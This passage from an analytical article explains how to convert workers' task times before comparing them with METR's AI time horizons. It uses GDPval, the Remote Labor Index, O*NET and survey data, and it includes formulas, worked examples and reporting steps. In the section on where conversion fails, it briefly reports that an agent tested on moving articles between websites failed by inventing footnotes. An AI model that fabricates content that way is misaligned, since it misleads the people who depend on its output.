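None of these correlations can show whether a model's estimates reflect a newcomer's time or an incumbent's. If every estimate were five times the incumbent's time, the correlation on a logarithmic scale would be perfect. Rankings have the same limitation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations rank tasks by length, and their method agreed with the combined ranking about as well as a typical individual worker did. Workers who all took five times as long would have produced the same ranking. METR's other result is more useful here because it compares the size of the estimates. On average, the model's were within a factor of two to three of the staff's.

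One result hints that models' estimates are too long for incumbents. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked a model directly for task durations and multiplied them by how often workers do each task. The total exceeded the hours people work. The model may have estimated times for someone less familiar with the job, although overlapping O*NET tasks would also inflate the total.

Their solution was to make the times add up to a working day:

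f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … = 7 hours

- f is how many times a day workers do a task, according to O*NET's survey.
- w is the time for doing it once.

The frequencies and the length of the day describe people who hold the job, so the resulting times are incumbents' times. They are less certain for single tasks. If a clerk updates ten records and writes one report in a seven-hour day, and we know only that the report takes longer than one update, an update could take anything from a few seconds to 38 minutes. Real occupations have more tasks, and each comparison between tasks narrows the range. Even so, the most divergent solutions that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found differed from the published one by an average of 1.5 hours in a seven-hour day.

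### Experienced workers' times for tasks that include the context

A professional's time doesn't always need converting to be compared with METR's horizons, because the need depends on what information the AI system receives. GDPval's prompts contain the full context of the task, with up to 38 reference files. The professional may have been fast because they already knew the job, but the model gets the relevant part of that knowledge in writing.

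GDPval has both professionals' times and models' results, which allows a rough test. The 220 tasks that experts graded have a median duration of five hours, and GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. With the same steepness as in the earlier examples (β = 0.86), the prediction from the unconverted time is:

σ(0.86 × (ln 2.28 − ln 5)) = 0.34

| Model | Horizon | Prediction, unconverted time | Prediction, time multiplied by 5 | Share of comparisons the model won |
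|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 min | 5% | 1% | 13% |
| o3 | 110 min | 30% | 10% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 34% | 11% | 39% |

The unconverted times come much closer for all three models. Winning a comparison with a professional's work isn't the same as passing one of METR's tests, but that difference probably doesn't explain why the converted times fit poorly. Other experts who reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the professional's. Counting acceptable work as a success would raise the last column further. For tasks that come with their context, a slowdown factor near 1 therefore fits better than a factor of 5.

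Patwardhan and colleagues also tried shorter prompts that left out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A duration from GDPval would need converting if an agent were given such a short prompt.

The Remote Labor Index shows that the right baseline doesn't guarantee a good prediction. Its freelancers resemble the people METR timed, so their hours need no conversion. GPT-5's horizon implies a 20% chance of success on a project of median length, but in October 2025 no agent that Mazeika and colleagues tested, including GPT-5, completed more than 2.5% of the projects to a standard a client would accept. Many of the projects were animations, 3D models and other design work, and a horizon measured on software tasks is a poor guide to performance on such work.

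The MIT survey's times are the hardest to classify. The scenarios are invented, so nobody has context for them, but respondents may have pictured the same work at their own employer. The average estimate was 10.6 hours, and 20 hours in computing and mathematical occupations, although the answers respondents graded were at most 700 words long. Many respondents probably estimated the time for the whole job, including collecting the information the scenario already provided. Nearly all gave their estimate after reading the AI answers, which may also have influenced it.

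### The conversion

When the AI system won't have the incumbent's context, the incumbent's time must be multiplied by the slowdown factor k before it goes into METR's curve:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln(k × t)))

Here t is the incumbent's time and h is the published horizon, which is in newcomers' time. Dividing h by k gives the same answer as multiplying t by k, but doing both would apply the correction twice.

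Take a task that incumbents finish in two hours and an AI system with a 16-hour horizon. Comparing the two directly gives:

σ(0.86 × (ln 16 − ln 2)) = 0.86

With METR's range for the slowdown factor, the task counts as 10 to 36 hours of a newcomer's work:

σ(0.86 × (ln 16 − ln 10)) = 0.60

σ(0.86 × (ln 16 − ln 36)) = 0.33

The direct comparison makes a task the system may well fail look fairly safe to delegate. But both inputs to the correction are weak. The factors of 5 and 18 come from four issues in one software repository and may be smaller on longer tasks. The steepness of 0.86 is illustrative, and the choice of baseline matters less if the curve is flatter.

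Mertens and colleagues provide two flatter curves. In their refit of METR's data, the log-odds of success fell by 1.08 for each tenfold increase in duration, which we divide by ln 10 to get β = 0.47 on the scale used here. In their own survey, the log-odds fell by only 0.27, or β = 0.12.

| Slowdown factor | Converted duration | β = 0.86 | β = 0.47 | β = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 hours | 86% | 73% | 56% |
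| 5 | 10 hours | 60% | 55% | 51% |
| 12 | 24 hours | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| 18 | 36 hours | 33% | 41% | 48% |

On the survey's curve, even a factor of 18 changes the prediction by only eight percentage points. Errors in respondents' estimates could have flattened that curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculated that the median error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR, which they consider implausible. Barry's figures imply a median error of about a factor of 2 for the estimates METR uses. Differences in the tasks and the grading are a more likely explanation.

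In about half of the survey's occupational groups, including legal work, longer tasks were not measurably harder for AI. A horizon is therefore almost uninformative for those occupations, whichever baseline an analyst chooses. When success barely falls with task length, the horizon is also very sensitive to the grading standard. In the March 2026 version of the study, Mertens and colleagues put the horizon of leading models from spring 2024 at about three hours for minimally sufficient work but nine minutes for work of average quality. That twentyfold difference is larger than any slowdown factor METR found.

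Analysts do compare insiders' times with horizons directly. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), a writer considered whether AI could rebuild the interactive website for an economic model. The writer guessed that someone familiar with the underlying paper would need several days, and compared this with the horizon of about one day they expected AI to reach by December. If "several" means three eight-hour days, the direct comparison gives a 28% chance of success, and applying a slowdown factor of 5 reduces it to 9%. The writer settled on 10%, but they based this on the difficulty of the code and did not correct for context. A factor of 5 may be too high here, since the agent could read the paper and the original site.

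### Matching the baseline to the question

| Question | Human time to use |
|---|---|
| Can an agent do this task? | A low-context worker's time, or an incumbent's time multiplied by the slowdown factor |
| What would an employer save by giving an incumbent's task to an agent? | The incumbent's time |
| Could an agent replace a new hire or a contractor? | A low-context worker's time |

The second question needs the first one's answer as well, so a calculation of savings often contains both baselines. Suppose an incumbent needs two hours for the task in the conversion example and half an hour to check the agent's work. As before, the share of time saved is the chance of success minus the checking time as a fraction of the task. With a slowdown factor of 5, the agent succeeds 60% of the time:

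0.60 − 0.5 / 2 = 0.35

The employer saves 35% of the incumbent's time. Using the incumbent's two hours for both parts would give 61%, because the predicted success rate would be too high. Using the newcomer's ten hours for both would give 55%, because the half-hour of checking would be too small a share of the task's time. If the factor is 18, the true saving is 8%.

GDPval's published savings also mix two kinds of worker. Professionals needed an average of 404 minutes for the graded tasks, and graders took 109 minutes to assess a model's work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a worker who tries GPT-5 once, and redoes the task if the result isn't good enough, is 1.12 times as fast, which saves 11% of their time. But the graders were outsiders who first had to read the request and the files. METR's maintainers checked solutions 2.3 times as fast as its contractors. If the person who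 normally does the task could check the model's work that much faster than a grader, the saving would be 26%.

Errors in the 404 minutes that professionals reported matter just as much. If professionals could really do the work in half that time, trying GPT-5 first would take them 17% longer than doing it themselves. A contractor who needed five times the reported time would save 33% of their own time by trying GPT-5 first.

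Anthropic's estimates are similarly sensitive. Claude's figures imply that AI cuts a 90-minute task to about 18 minutes, but Anthropic can't account for time people spend on the task outside the conversation. If they spend half an hour checking the output, the task takes about 48 minutes. That saves about 42 minutes for someone who would have needed 90, but an incumbent who would have needed 45 loses about 3.

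Whether a task counts as "exposed" to AI can depend on the baseline. Mouchel and colleagues call a task exposed if AI cuts its completion time by at least half at equal quality. Suppose an agent succeeds 70% of the time and checking its work takes half an hour. An experienced worker who needs one hour for the task saves 20%, while a newcomer who needs five hours saves 60%, so the task is exposed only for the newcomer.

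The choice of baseline has less effect on studies that weight tasks by their share of working time. If newcomers took five times as long on everything, each task would take up the same share of their time as of an incumbent's. The shares would differ only if newcomers were slowed more on some tasks than on others. Incumbents' shares are the right weights for estimates about existing jobs, and using them can change the results a great deal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that 37% of an actuary's tasks are highly exposed to AI, but that those tasks take up 89% of an actuary's time.

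### How to report a mapping

An occupational mapping that uses time horizons should let readers redo it with another baseline. The following steps would make that possible:

1. Name the people whose time the study uses. Give their experience in the occupation and, separately, their familiarity with the employer, files and tools that the task involves.
2. State whether they were timed, recalled a time, or imagined one, or whether a model made the estimate. State also whether the time includes finding information and checking the result.
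3. Describe what the AI system receives. If the prompt contains everything an incumbent would use, take a slowdown factor of 1 as the main case.
4. Otherwise, convert the durations with a range of factors. Until someone measures the occupation in question, 1, 5 and 18 are reasonable values, with a note that the last two come from one repository.
5. Report the chance of success for each factor, and report time savings for both an incumbent and a newcomer.
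6. Repeat the calculation with a flatter curve.
7. List the tasks that can't be converted, and leave them out of the percentages.

GDPval's durations can illustrate the fourth and fifth steps. A quarter of its 1,320 tasks take professionals up to two hours, half take up to four hours, and three-quarters take up to eight. For an AI system with a 16-hour horizon, the results would be:

| What the agent has | Slowdown factor | Longest task with at least a 50% chance, in professionals' time | Share of tasks |
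|---|---|---|---|
| The full context | 1 | 16 hours | Over 75% |
| Only the request | 5 | 3 hours 12 minutes | Between 25% and 50% |
| Only the request | 18 | 53 minutes | Under 25% |

A headline based only on the first row would be accurate for the benchmark but could be badly wrong for an office where nobody has written down the context.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* already reports results this way for a related choice. Some tasks would be exposed only if AI had extra software, access to a company's internal data or the ability to interpret images. How much credit to give these tasks today is a matter of judgment, so Mouchel and colleagues publish results for a range of answers. In one version of their index, 8.6 million American workers are in occupations that score above 0.5 if these tasks get no credit, and 45 million if they get full credit. Internal data is a large part of what a newcomer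 lacks, so a study of time horizons could report a similar range.

### Where conversion fails

A slowdown factor corrects only for who did the work, so a prediction can still be wrong because of the kind of work. The Epoch AI writer spends about two hours moving each finished article from Google Docs to two websites. The agents the writer tried in early 2026 failed, one of them by inventing the footnotes. Comparing those two hours directly with the five-hour horizon that Epoch AI uses as an example predicts success 69% of the time, and a slowdown factor of 5 lowers that to 36%. But METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a screen and clicking. Shortening the five-hour horizon by that much lowers the prediction to between 4% and 8%, even without a slowdown factor.

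Many O*NET entries also have no definite length. "Write fiction or nonfiction prose" could mean a paragraph or a novel, and the relevant time horizon depends on which it is. We can't infer the task's length from the share of the day a writer spends on prose, because someone who writes for three hours a day may need three months to finish a piece. Mazeika and colleagues rejected O*NET as a way to classify their projects partly because it describes continuing responsibilities rather than work with a clear end.

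Conversion fails completely when a newcomer could never finish the task, as with emails that only the recipient knows how to answer. If the recipient needs five minutes to reply, multiplying by 18 gives 90 minutes, and a system with a 16-hour horizon would have a predicted 88% chance of success. But the true slowdown factor is infinite, and the agent can only guess at the answer until someone gives it the missing fact, after which the task may be easy.

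Published benchmarks can't show what share of tasks depends on information that isn't written down, because they exclude those tasks. GDPval excludes work that depends on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client, which rules out whole categories such as customer service and project management. The MIT survey uses only scenarios that contain all the necessary information. An analyst could find the missing share by also asking incumbents whether a skilled outsider could finish each task using only what is written down.
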